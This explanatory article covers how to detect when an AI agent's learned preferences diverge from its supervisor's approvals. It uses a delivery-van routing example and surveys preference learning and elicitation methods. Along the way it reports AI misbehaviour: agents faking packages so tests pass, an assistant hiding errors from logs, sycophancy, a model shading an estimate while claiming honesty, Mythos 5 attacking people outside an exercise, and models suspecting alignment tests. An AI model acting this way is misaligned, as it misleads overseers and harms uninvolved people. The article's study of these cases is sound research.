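# Detecting when an AI agent's learned values diverge from its supervisor's approvals

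## What an agent learns to prefer and what a supervisor approves

An AI agent is a computer system that picks an action, observes what follows and picks again. It may plan a van's deliveries, install software or carry a cup across a kitchen. Developers can rarely write down every choice an agent should make, so they train it on numerical rewards or on people's judgements of its behaviour. Through training, the agent learns to rank the actions available to it. This learned ranking shows in its internal scores or in its choices. An agent "prefers" one action to another if it ranks that action higher, whether or not it feels anything.

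The supervisor is the person or group entitled to accept or reject what the agent does, and each recorded acceptance is an approval. Divergence occurs when the agent ranks two actions in the opposite order from the one its supervisor would choose if adequately informed and paying attention. An agent that matches its supervisor well when it enters service can still diverge months later, after a road closure, a software update or a change of mind among the dispatchers. Divergence is hard to detect because usually neither ranking is recorded. The agent's ranking may be hidden inside a neural network, and the supervisor may not form a considered judgement until somebody asks for one.

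### Four delivery routes

For example, a simple routing agent gives each route a score equal to its minutes plus a number w for each school the van passes, and it prefers routes with lower scores. So w is the number of extra minutes worth driving to avoid one school. The supervisor, a dispatcher, has a w of 10, but the agent came out of training with a w of 4.

| Route | Minutes | Schools passed | Supervisor's cost (w = 10) | Agent's cost (w = 4) |
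|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Q | 24 | 1 | 34 | 28 |
| R | 38 | 0 | 38 | 38 |
| T | 36 | 1 | 46 | 40 |

The supervisor ranks the routes P, Q, R, T from best to worst. The agent ranks them Q, P, R, T, so it drives Q. They disagree about only one of the six pairs, P and Q, but that disagreement changes which route the van takes. On the supervisor's measure, where lower is better, Q scores 34 and P scores 30.

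An agent can have the wrong w and still rank the routes correctly. P beats Q when w is above 6, Q beats R when w is below 14, and R beats T when w is above 2. The other three pairs do not depend on w, so any w between 6 and 14 gives the supervisor's order. An agent with a w of 7 would pass every test built from these four routes but would disagree with the supervisor about a new road that passes a school and saves eight minutes.

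### Policy, reward, reward model and value function

A policy is the rule by which an agent acts. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines it as a mapping from everything the agent has done and observed so far to a probability for each possible next action. Sorting the actions by probability gives a ranking, but a policy that always drives Q identifies only the favourite and leaves P, R and T unranked.

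A reward is a number attached to a step or an outcome, with higher numbers for better ones. For the van, it is the cost with a minus sign. Adding up the rewards along each route gives a total, and sorting these totals ranks the routes. When nobody can write the reward down, developers train a reward model, a separate model that learns from human judgements to score actions or outputs. This model can rank anything it can score, including routes the van never takes.

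The value function is the agent's estimate of the total future reward that follows from a state or an action. It can rank two turns at a junction differently from the reward for the next step alone. Suppose P starts with a 5-minute road and Q with a 9-minute one, and neither road passes the school. The reward for the next step is higher for the turn towards P. The value function also includes the rest of the journey, which the agent estimates at 25 for P and 19 for Q (15 minutes plus 4 for one school). The totals are 30 for P and 28 for Q, and lower is better, so the agent turns towards Q. Someone who inferred the agent's ranking from the step rewards would wrongly conclude that it prefers P.

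A reward model and a policy can also disagree inside one system. Leike and colleagues say an advantage of their approach is that developers can check the two separately. A reward model with a w of 10 would score P highest, but the van might still drive Q because the route search stopped too early. Saisubramanian (2024) points out in *User-Aligned Assessment of Agent Learning and Operation for Reliable Autonomy* that it is hard to tell from behaviour alone which part failed.

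Real routing systems use rewards of a similar form. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a reward function learned from recorded trips. The system computes the reward for each stretch of road once and stores it, then uses an ordinary search to find the best path. A learned policy would instead have to run again at every step of every request. One baseline in the study, predicted travel time plus manually designed penalties, resembles the van's minutes plus w. Worldwide, this baseline reproduced the exact route that drivers had taken on about 43% of trips, compared with about 50% for the learned reward.

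### Learning a reward from comparisons

The usual method of learning rewards from people's preferences goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which made it work with deep neural networks on video games and simulated robots. Three processes ran at the same time. The agent acted and adjusted its policy to raise the reward predicted by a reward model. The software drew pairs of one- to two-second clips from the agent's behaviour, and a person marked the better clip, called a tie or declined to compare them. The reward model adjusted its scores to fit all the answers so far.

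The fit relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning scores into choice probabilities. With r(A) for the predicted reward summed over clip A, it reads:

P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B))

The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. Let four fewer minutes count as one more unit of reward. By the supervisor's measure, P is better than Q by four minutes, so the formula gives about a 73% chance that the supervisor picks P. P is better than T by 16 minutes, which raises the chance to about 98%. Training adjusts the scores to make these probabilities match the recorded answers as closely as possible. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that an answer was random, because people make mistakes even on easy pairs.

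The method needed little human time. With 700 comparisons per task, agents performed nearly as well on simulated robotics tasks as agents trained on the true reward. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, given in under an hour. But when the comparisons came only from the start of training, the reward model captured only part of what mattered. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played endless rallies. In this test a program answered the comparisons using the game's true reward, so human error did not cause the failure. The comparisons covered only the agent's early behaviour, and it later behaved in ways that none of them covered.

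Rewards now also come from AI models acting as judges and from automatic checks such as software tests, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. All of these are proxies, measurable scores that stand in for what people want. The survey defines a reward as misspecified when the proxy fails to preserve the preference ordering that the true objective would give. On the four routes, a w of 7 preserves that ordering, but a w of 4 does not.

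### Clicks, considered judgements, words and deeds

Suppose the dispatcher's screen shows only travel times. The agent proposes Q at 24 minutes and the dispatcher clicks "accept", but would have chosen P if the screen had also shown the school. If the agent runs on a language model, it may say, when asked about its preferences, that it avoids schools where possible, and then drive Q. The click, the informed judgement, the agent's statement and the agent's action are four separate pieces of evidence, and a log that compares only clicks with trips would show perfect agreement.

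A person who lacks information can reward behavior they don't want. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that installs software. Two runs hit an error, but in one of them the assistant redirects the error message so that it doesn't appear in the logs. A person who sees only the logs prefers that run, and training on that preference rewards the hiding. Attention and mood also affect what people approve. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an April 2025 update to ChatGPT's model that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward. The model became markedly more flattering and began to validate doubts and urge impulsive acts. OpenAI blamed a combination of changes, including the clicks, and withdrew the update within days.

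Economists distinguish between stated preferences, which are what people claim to prefer, and revealed preferences, which are what their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models by comparing the principles a model endorses in general with its decisions in detailed scenarios. A decision in a scenario is still only a statement if it has no consequences, so the experiments in *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) required twenty models to carry out the tasks they chose.

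The measured gap between what a model says it prefers and what it chooses depends heavily on how the experimenter asks. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), letting models give a neutral answer to abstract questions brought their stated rankings much closer to their forced choices in concrete scenarios. When the concrete scenarios also offered a neutral answer, many models kept picking it, and the correlation between the two dropped to around zero or below.

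Divergence, as defined above, is a difference between the agent's ranking and the supervisor's informed judgement. The agent's actions leave some evidence of its ranking, but the informed judgement usually has to come from an audit, in which a person carefully examines a case sampled from deployment.

### How the two sides come apart

Sometimes the ranking is wrong from the start. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) describe a person teaching a robot to carry a mug of coffee. The robot's reward, like the van's cost, is a weighted sum of features. The teacher concentrates on the laptop on the table and pays little attention to how close the robot comes to people, so the demonstrations give a misleading weight for that distance. A weight can also be wrong when the teacher makes no mistake, because several reward functions may fit the same demonstrations. If every school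 route in the van's training data saved three minutes or less, and the dispatcher always refused it, any w above 3 fits the data perfectly, whether it is 4 or 10.

A second cause is pressure on a proxy. Training, or an agent's own search for a way to finish a task, tends to find ways to raise a score without serving its purpose, so the score can keep rising while quality falls. Matter (2026), in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, tested agents that set up software and treat passing tests as proof of success. Each test project needed a package that the agent had no legitimate way to obtain. The agents usually wrote a fake package so that the tests passed, and the surrounding software mostly recorded a success. Adding a rule against this to the prompt of one system, SetupX, reduced the faking from all 16 runs to 15 of 24. Some of the pressure came from the instructions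 rather than from training. In another system, Repo2Run, combining a rule with a clear way to stop and report worked only after Matter also replaced the prompt with one that put less weight on passing tests.

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is exactly right, if training never reveals the difference between that goal and the intended one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a video-game agent that received a reward if and only if it collected a coin. It learned to go to the end of the level, which closely coincided with getting the coin in training but not afterwards. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent stays competent in unfamiliar conditions but pursues an unintended goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines a distinguishing case as one in which the true goal and the proxy favour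 different behaviour. The danger is greatest when the share of distinguishing cases is near zero in training and near one in deployment. Predicting what an agent will do after such a shift is still an open problem, which *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies using agents from over 100 training pipelines, each run in more than 250 unfamiliar environments.

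An agent's values can diverge from its supervisor's without the agent changing, if the supervisor's preferences change. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) give the example of a household assistant whose memory says that its user likes Coke, when the user now prefers Sprite. The assistant is certain, so it does not ask. Liang and colleagues call this state "confidently wrong" and prove, in a simplified model, that if an agent never takes corrections after acting, its mistakes keep growing in proportion to the time it runs. However, a changed answer is weak evidence of a changed preference. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) showed 404 people the same choices between hypothetical kidney patients several times within about two weeks, and on average people changed their answers 6–20% of the time. A change of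 preference can also remove a divergence. If the dispatcher's w fell to 5 during the school holidays, the supervisor's order would become Q, P, R, T and the agent would be right.

The last cause is a feature that the agent lacks. Most research on delivery routing minimises time or operating cost, but experienced drivers also weigh convenience and safety. To capture that knowledge, Amazon released 9,184 of its drivers' past routes for a research contest (Merchán, Arora and colleagues, 2022, *2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge*). Adjusting weights cannot make up for a missing feature. Suppose the dispatcher preferred R to P because P runs down a street too narrow for the van. Neither route passes a school, so their costs stay at 38 and 30 at any value of w. In robotics, *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) proposed that when a robot's existing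 features cannot account for a person's correction, the robot should ask for data that teaches it the missing feature.

These causes mix in practice and can look identical from outside, since in each case the van drives Q and the dispatcher objects. That is a reason to work in a fixed order, starting with the agent's ranking, which shows which pairs are close enough to be worth a supervisor's time. Next comes preference elicitation, which means asking supervisors questions or observing their choices to learn what they prefer. Then comes a check on how much their approvals reveal, since a careless click on Q looks the same in a log as a considered one. Comparing the two rankings requires having both and some idea of how far to trust them. The result is out of date after the next retraining or the next change in the dispatch office, so monitoring has to follow. Diagnosis comes last, and the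 remedy depends on it, because more comparisons may correct a w of 4 but won't help an agent that has no way to represent a narrow street.

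## Reading the agent's ranking

How someone can read an agent's ranking depends on what they can see. A company that built its own routing agent can usually see the score of every route, while a customer who bought the agent may see only where the van goes. If the agent runs on a language model, both can also ask it questions. Asking is easy, but in several experiments the answers poorly predicted what the model then did.

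### Logging scores

If the agent computes scores, the software should record the score of every candidate action, including rejected ones, each time the agent chooses. A log of completed trips contains only Q's score of 28. The full log also contains P at 30, R at 38 and T at 40, which gives the whole order and shows that P's score was only two minutes higher than Q's. Each entry should also include the travel times and schools used in the scores, the version of the agent and the action it finally took. Anyone can then calculate the weight w from the entry. Q takes 24 minutes, passes one school and scores 28, so w is 4.

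This kind of log omits any candidate the agent never considered. If the route search stops before it reaches P, the log has no score for P, and the tester has to feed P to the scoring function by hand. The logged score must also be the one the agent acts on. The van's software searches for the route with the lowest cost, so sorting routes by cost gives its ranking. Developers of language models, however, typically use a reward model during training and leave it out of the finished product. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) warns against confusing such a reward model with the language model's own values. The reward model's scores show what training favoured, which the language model may not have learned.

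Scores from a single situation rank its candidates directly, but scores from different situations may not be comparable. Suppose that on a longer trip the agent's two candidates score 61 and 70. The agent picks the 61, even though that score is worse than the 40 for T, its last choice on the short trip. The scores differ because the trips differ in length, and the agent never has to choose between the trips.

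Scores from a learned reward may also not be comparable across situations. Adding 100 to every score in one situation leaves the differences between its options unchanged, so the Bradley–Terry formula predicts the same answers when people compare those options. If people only compared options within the same situation, their comparisons can't determine each situation's overall level. Retraining can also stretch the scale, which widens every gap but keeps the order. A score measured in minutes mostly avoids these problems, because a two-minute gap means the same on every trip. For a learned score with no unit, it is safer to compare the order of the candidates one situation at a time.

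### Counting choices

When only the agent's choices are visible, the basic method is to repeat the same choice many times and count how often it picks each option. Suppose the agent behaves somewhat randomly and, offered P and Q twenty times, drives Q thirteen times. That is 65%, but with so few runs the 95% interval is about 43% to 82%, so the agent may not favour Q at all. With 65 choices of Q in 100 runs, the interval narrows to about 55% to 74%. Close pairs need the most repeats, and they are also the ones that a small error in w can reverse.

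An agent with no randomness will drive Q every time, so the tester learns nothing by repeating the choice and more by changing the options. In a simulator, the tester can raise Q's travel time a minute at a time until the agent switches to P. An agent with a w of 4 switches once Q takes more than 26 minutes, and w is the difference between 30 and 26. Mazeika and colleagues used the same idea to measure how language models trade money now against money later. They offered $1,000 now or a larger sum after a delay and estimated the sum at which a model was indifferent. Closing roads reveals the rest of the order. The agent takes P when Q is closed and R when P is closed as well, which leaves T last.

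A count applies only to the context where the tester took it. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) measured how often language models chose a premium option when the prompt framed the purchase as a pleasure or a practical matter. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose it under the pleasure framing. Describing the purchase as a special treat raised the rate by 248%, and paying with a gift card instead of a checking account raised it by 36%. A delivery agent built on such a model might choose differently when its instructions mention a parent's complaint, so the repeats should cover the contexts the agent will work in.

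Testers can also use this sensitivity. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts that differ in one feature that should not affect the answer, samples many answers to each and compares the distributions. In one test, coding agents graded text responses listed in a file. The same model had written all of them, but the file attributed them to different models, and every agent gave higher marks to those attributed to more capable models. Testers could not have seen this from a single grading. Matching distributions are harder to interpret, because the agent may have no preference between the two versions or may be keeping its preferences out of the task.

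### Fitting a scale to a language model's answers

A tester can ask a language model about pairs of options it would rarely meet at work. The usual format is a forced choice, in which the prompt describes two outcomes and permits only the answer "A" or "B". Mazeika and colleagues used 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They gave the model most prompts ten times and also swapped the order of the two outcomes.

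Swapping the order of the options matters because a model may favour a letter. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option came first. It chose the money in both orders when the sum rose to $10,000, and the car in both orders when it fell to $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that when the format forbids a tie, the model expresses indifference by always answering "A". Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50% preference for each option, and across many models this made the fitted scale better at predicting new answers.

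The Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, turns the averaged answers into a scale. It gives each option a utility, a number for how highly the language model ranks it, and treats that number as slightly different each time someone asks. The utility of option x follows a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). On each question the model draws one value for x and another for y, and the higher value wins. The difference between the two draws also follows a bell curve, with mean μ(x) − μ(y) and variance σ²(x) + σ²(y). This gives:

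P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Unlike the basic Bradley–Terry formula, this one allows answers to vary more for some options than for others. To fit it, software starts with guesses for every μ and σ, computes the predicted share for each pair, and adjusts the guesses until the error between the predicted and observed shares stops falling.

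Suppose a dispatch agent answers 100 questions about each of two pairs, with each option listed first in half of them. It prefers Q to P 65 times and P to R 95 times. Assume for simplicity that every variance is one half, so the square root of the sum of any two is 1. Since Φ(0.39) is about 65% and Φ(1.64) about 95%, Q lies 0.39 above P, and P lies 1.64 above R. Q therefore lies 2.03 above R, so we can expect the agent to prefer Q to R about 98% of the time.

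The agent has not yet compared Q and R, so that pair can test the fit. If it picks Q 97 times out of 100, a single scale describes all three pairs. If it picks R 60 times, its answers form a cycle, and no scale can reproduce them. Researchers call such reserved pairs held-out, and usually measure accuracy as the share of them for which the scale predicts the more frequent answer.

The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of outcomes. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) applied the method to 144 scenarios and compared all 10,296 pairs ten times each, which took 102,960 queries. Mazeika and colleagues' 500 outcomes would make 124,750 pairs, so they chose pairs as they went along, favouring those with similar fitted means and few comparisons so far. Other methods look for the smallest sufficient set of questions.

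Fits of this kind are generally good. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted 28 scales, one for each of seven models in each of four domains (religions, animal species, countries and political policies). Mean held-out accuracy was 0.944, and the lowest was 0.889. On average, the scales got about one pair in eighteen wrong, and the errors are probably concentrated in pairs whose options sit close together on the scale. In the van example, a scale could order five of the six pairs correctly and still get the pair that decides the trip wrong.

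### Whether the fitted ranking predicts conduct

Mazeika and colleagues take coherent rankings as a sign that value systems are emerging in language models. Across 23 models, the larger ones' answers fitted a single scale better, and for the largest the probability of a circular preference among three outcomes fell below 1%. The models' internal activity also predicted the fitted utilities. Some of the rankings were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, although it may deny having such a preference when asked directly.

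The test closest to actual behavior asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time.

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether a model works harder for an outcome it ranks highly. The models wrote essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated Chinese into English. Each prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the model's entry won. For every task, a model wrote one entry for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. Three AI judges compared the entries in each of the 8,400 pairs without seeing the promised outcomes. Other comparisons used the same tasks but changed something else in the prompt.

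| What differed between the two prompts | Comparisons won by the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Promised outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Direct request for effort, against none | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator, against "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful cause, against no cause | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The effort result shows that the models could do better work and that the judges could detect it. The models also wrote worse entries for harmful causes, so a promised outcome can affect quality. Only the models' own rankings made no detectable difference. Zhou and Ackerman checked whether the promised outcomes were too similar in value, but wider gaps in utility did not produce more wins. Letting the models reason before writing essays did not help either.

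The two studies are compatible. Zhou and Ackerman reproduced the coherent rankings, then found that they failed as incentives. Mazeika and colleagues showed that one scale summarises a model's answers to choice questions, and that it fits larger models better. Calling the scale a value system adds the claim that it guides what the model does. The museum fire is weak evidence for that claim, because naming a painting is still answering a question.

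But a ranking could affect behaviour without acting as an incentive. The van, for example, can choose Q every time without driving any better for it. Zhou and Ackerman did not test whether a ranking of actions predicts which action an agent takes, and they left out the newest frontier models because of the cost. Their suggestion that misaligned-looking preferences are "not necessarily a safety concern" is reasonable for promised rewards in writing tasks, but their experiment does not support extending it to an agent's choice of actions.

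Some evidence suggests the opposite. Betley and colleagues asked models which leisure activities they preferred, then in a separate conversation asked them to break a user's tie between two activities at random. In the GPT and Gemini models and some of the Claude models, the supposedly random picks correlated with the stated preferences. In another test, a user asked for an estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes and promised to donate to a good cause if it was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 lowered its estimate from 54 million to 36 million while insisting it was being honest.

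In an exploratory experiment by Betley and colleagues, models tried harder to complete a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. Completing the transfer was itself the favoured outcome, whereas in the writing competitions the favoured outcome was a prize that depended on winning. This may explain why the results differ, though neither study tests it. Betley and colleagues also note that many of the biases they found are small and that some of their tasks are artificial.

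Even when a ranking carries over, its weights may change. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated the same models' preferences twice, from one-off decisions of the kind economists use to measure preferences and from play in strategic games. The one-off decisions implied more concern for the other player's payoff and for the environment than the games did. A delivery agent with the same tendency might answer questions as if w were 10 but drive as if it were 4.

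### How the format changes the gap

Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o and its smaller version kept much the same ranking when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options or placed the questions inside software logs. These changes don't alter the choice itself, and deeper changes to the method can have larger effects. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites earlier work in which the apparent consistency of models' values depended strongly on how researchers elicited them.

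*Mind the Gap* measured how much a neutral answer matters for 24 models and 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. For the stated ranking, the models compared the values in the abstract, two at a time. For the revealed ranking, they chose between actions in 3,000 scenarios from a collection called AIRiskDilemmas. Each choice counted as a win for the values behind the chosen action and a loss for those behind the other. These results determined each value's Elo rating, a system used in chess that awards more points for beating a stronger opponent. A rank correlation then compared the two rankings, with 1 for identical orders and 0 for no relation.

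When both parts forced a choice, the correlation varied widely between models and was about 0.2 for one large Llama model. Letting that model answer "equal preference" or "depends" in the abstract part raised the correlation to about 0.7, because the ranking then excluded pairs on which the model had no firm preference. When the scenarios offered neutral answers too, the correlation collapsed because too few firm choices remained for a stable revealed ranking.

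The size of the gap therefore depends on the format used to measure it, and a figure means little unless the format is given too. A high share of neutral answers is also informative. If the dispatcher's agent answers "depends" whenever someone asks about schools, it may have no fixed w to report, and the tester would do better to vary the traffic and the time of day to see what the answer depends on. Giving the agent its stated ranking as an instruction does not reliably close the gap. *Mind the Gap* tried this, and many models matched their stated rankings less well afterwards.

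### Answers and actions in the same scenario

All these comparisons set a model's answers against choices made in another setting. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, compared what a model said about an action with whether it took that action, starting both from the same point in the same task. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack people who had nothing to do with the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in a simulator where the model could do no harm. They started from a summary of the model's work so far and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the target and the limits of the exercise.

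As information was added, Mythos 5 more often answered that an attack would harm a real person and was not permitted, but its conduct did not change. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in circumstances where, when asked directly, they answered that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and conduct depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the person was real, they found a clear gap in three models.

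A tester who relied on the answers would have concluded that these models ranked holding back above attacking. The reasoning the models wrote while working was not a reliable substitute, since it mentioned harm to real people in only 11–57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. One possible explanation is that training in good conduct carries over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but Järviniemi and colleagues could not check this without details of the training. Their evidence comes only from cybersecurity exercises, so it does not show how often a delivery or office agent would behave this way.

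### What to rely on in deployment

For an agent already at work, the best evidence is a record of its real choices, with every candidate's score where scores exist. Unlike a questionnaire, this record doesn't require guessing whether the agent's answers match its behavior on the job. When the scores and actions disagree, the actions should determine the agent's ranking in practice, because the supervisor has to accept or reject those actions. The disagreement still helps locate the fault, which may be a route search that stops too early.

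A work log contains only situations that have already happened. To test dangerous situations without waiting for them to occur, the tester can put the agent in the middle of a simulated task, with its normal tools, instructions and history, and change one feature at a time. However, the agent may recognise the test. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 attempted the final step of an attack in 60% of runs, while newer Anthropic models rarely or never did. But the newer models also suspected an alignment test much more often, so the investigators could not say how much of the improvement was real. A tester should therefore record any sign that the agent suspects a test, and compare the simulated choices with the work log wherever they cover the same situations.

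Fitted scales are most useful for deciding what to simulate, because they can cover thousands of pairs with little effort and help identify those that are close or that the agent seems to rank wrongly. On present evidence, a suspicious ranking is a reason to run a test, but tests shouldn't be skipped just because a ranking looks reassuring. The agent's direct statements about its preferences deserve the least weight, but they belong in the record because a dispatcher may be relying on them to decide which routes to approve.

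## Asking supervisors what they prefer

A supervisor has no scores to log, so the tester has to infer w, the extra minutes a school is worth, from answers to questions. The form of the question limits what an answer can show. The table gives one possible answer to each form of question, assuming that the dispatcher makes no mistakes and cares only about minutes and schools.

| Form of question | Dispatcher's answer | What it implies about w |
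|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject | Approves Q | Nothing |
| Pairwise comparison | Prefers P to Q | Above 6 |
| Ranking | P, Q, R, T | Between 6 and 14 |
| Correction | Changes Q into a 33-minute route with no school | Above 9 |
| Demonstration | Draws P on a blank map | Above 6, if the dispatcher knew of Q |
| Written rule | "Avoid schools where possible" | No upper limit |

### What each form reveals and costs

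Approving a route takes one click, but it doesn't show whether the supervisor prefers that route to the others. Suppose the dispatcher accepts any route that scores below 40 on the supervisor's measure, where lower is better. P, Q and R all pass, so an agent that drives Q every day earns perfect approval even though the dispatcher would rather it drove P. If the screen never showed P, the approval of Q gives no information about P. High agreement between supervisors on yes-or-no questions can also mislead when nearly every route passes, because they would often agree by chance. *SoliReward* (2025), a study of reward models for generated video, cites about 89% agreement among people who filled in yes-or-no checklists, but two people who each said yes at random 94% of the time would agree about as often.

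In a pairwise comparison, the supervisor sees an option next to an alternative. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) uses comparisons because people often find it hard to demonstrate what they want or to give it a numerical score. People also use rating scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), which collected expert judgements of aesthetics, one annotator gave the extreme scores of 1 or 5 in 10% of cases and another in 81%. The annotators' rankings were more alike when they compared pairs. However, each comparison yields at most one bit of information and shows only which option is better, not whether either is acceptable.

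Forcing supervisors to choose between nearly equal options also adds noise. An "about equal" button helps, but some people overuse it. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, annotators called up to 26% of pairs ties, and those who called more ties agreed less with the group.

Ranking four routes settles six pairs at once, but the work grows quickly, since ten routes make 45 pairs. A ranking also doesn't show how large the gaps are. On the dispatcher's measure, P beats Q by four minutes and R beats T by eight, yet the routes in each pair are one place apart in the ranking.

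A supervisor who corrects an agent starts from what the agent proposed. Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013) asked people only for a robot movement slightly better than the current one, which is easier than producing the best one. The tester should therefore treat a correction as a comparison between the new version and the one it replaced. A dispatcher who drags Q off the school's street to make a 33-minute route has shown that they prefer the new route to Q, but P is still three minutes faster. The inference about w also fails if the dispatcher moved the route to avoid roadworks.

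A demonstration can reveal more than a comparison, because the person chooses from everything they can think of. But demonstrating takes more time and skill, and people don't always want an agent to copy them. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence that people prefer a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do. It also proves that, under a standard model of noisy demonstrations, collecting demonstrations first and then choosing comparisons gives at least as much information as the reverse order. A dispatch office with a record of routes its staff planned by hand already has demonstrations to start from.

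A written rule covers cases nobody has asked about, but it usually omits the trade-offs. If P is closed, an agent that follows "avoid schools where possible" literally will take R, at 38 minutes. The dispatcher would prefer Q, which comes to 34 minutes with the school counted.

### From an answer to an estimate

To allow for mistakes, the tester can use the Bradley–Terry model again, this time with the supervisor's cost. Offer the dispatcher two routes, one that passes a school and one that avoids it but takes d minutes longer. The chance of choosing the school-free route is:

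P(school-free | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w − d)/s))

Here s is the number of minutes that counts as one unit of reward, which was 4 in the earlier example. With that s and a d of 10, a dispatcher with a w of 14 picks the school-free route about 73% of the time, and one with a w of 10 picks it half the time. When s is small, a dispatcher's answers nearly always follow w, and they become almost random as s grows.

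The tester should estimate s from the answers as well. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, simulated a person choosing between gambles. When they fixed the error scale at a tenth or ten times its true value, asking more questions barely improved their estimate of the person's preferences. When they estimated the scale together with the preferences, the estimate kept improving as they asked more questions.

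Bayes' rule then turns an answer into a new estimate:

P(w | answer) = P(answer | w) × P(w) / P(answer)

After each answer, the tester updates the probability of each candidate value of w according to how well that value predicted the answer. Suppose the tester knows only that w lies between 0 and 20, with every value equally likely. Offering a school-free route that is 10 minutes slower tests whether w exceeds 10. If the dispatcher never errs, the answer rules out half the range, and the next question can halve what remains. Five such answers narrow the range from 20 minutes to 0.625.

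Now suppose each answer is right 80% of the time. One answer that w exceeds 10 raises the probability that it does from 50% to 80%. A second, independent answer that agrees raises it to 94%, which is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), while one that disagrees returns it to 50%. But a dispatcher who hears the same question twice within a minute may repeat the first answer from memory, in which case the second answer isn't independent and adds almost nothing.

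A fixed 80% chance of a correct answer is still too simple, because people make more mistakes on close calls, and repeated halving makes the calls closer. This dispatcher's w is exactly 10, so the first question is a tie. Whichever answer the dispatcher gives, the later questions approach 10 from one side. With s at 4, the chance of a correct answer drops from 78% on the second question to 54% on the fifth. The chance that all four of these answers are correct is about 16%.

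### Choosing the next question

When there are more features than schools and minutes, no midpoint is obvious, so software has to pick the question. Sadigh and colleagues used a method called volume removal, which picks the question whose answer should rule out as much of the range of candidate weights as possible. In practice, it picks questions for which both answers seem equally likely.

But an answer can also be unpredictable because the question is useless. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan et al., 2019) proved that no question scores higher under volume removal than showing the same option twice. If the screen shows P next to P, each answer has a 50% chance whatever w is, so the calculation halves the weight of every candidate and counts half the cloud as removed. The tester has learned nothing, because the candidates' relative weights haven't changed. Volume removal often works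 anyway, because the search usually settles on some other question before it finds this one.

Bıyık and colleagues proposed choosing the question with the largest information gain instead. For a question Q* with answer q, the gain is:

I(w; q | Q*) = H(q | Q*) − E_w[ H(q | w, Q*) ]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term is the tester's uncertainty about what the supervisor will answer. The second term is the uncertainty that would remain if the tester knew w, averaged over the candidate values of w. This term is large when the supervisor would be close to guessing. A good question therefore has an answer that the tester can't predict but the supervisor finds clear. Comparing P with itself scores 1 − 1 = 0, while a question that splits the candidates evenly and that the supervisor always answers correctly scores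 1 − 0 = 1.

Suppose the tester wants to know whether w exceeds 10, with s at 4 and w equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20. Asking the dispatcher to weigh one school against 10 minutes gives the tester about 0.26 bits of information. Asking about three schools against 30 minutes tests the same threshold but gives about 0.68 bits. For a dispatcher with a w of 14, the better route's advantage grows from 4 minutes to 12, and the chance of picking it rises from 73% to 95%. The larger gain depends on the third school mattering as much as the first and longer routes being no harder to judge, so the tester should check the result against ordinary trips.

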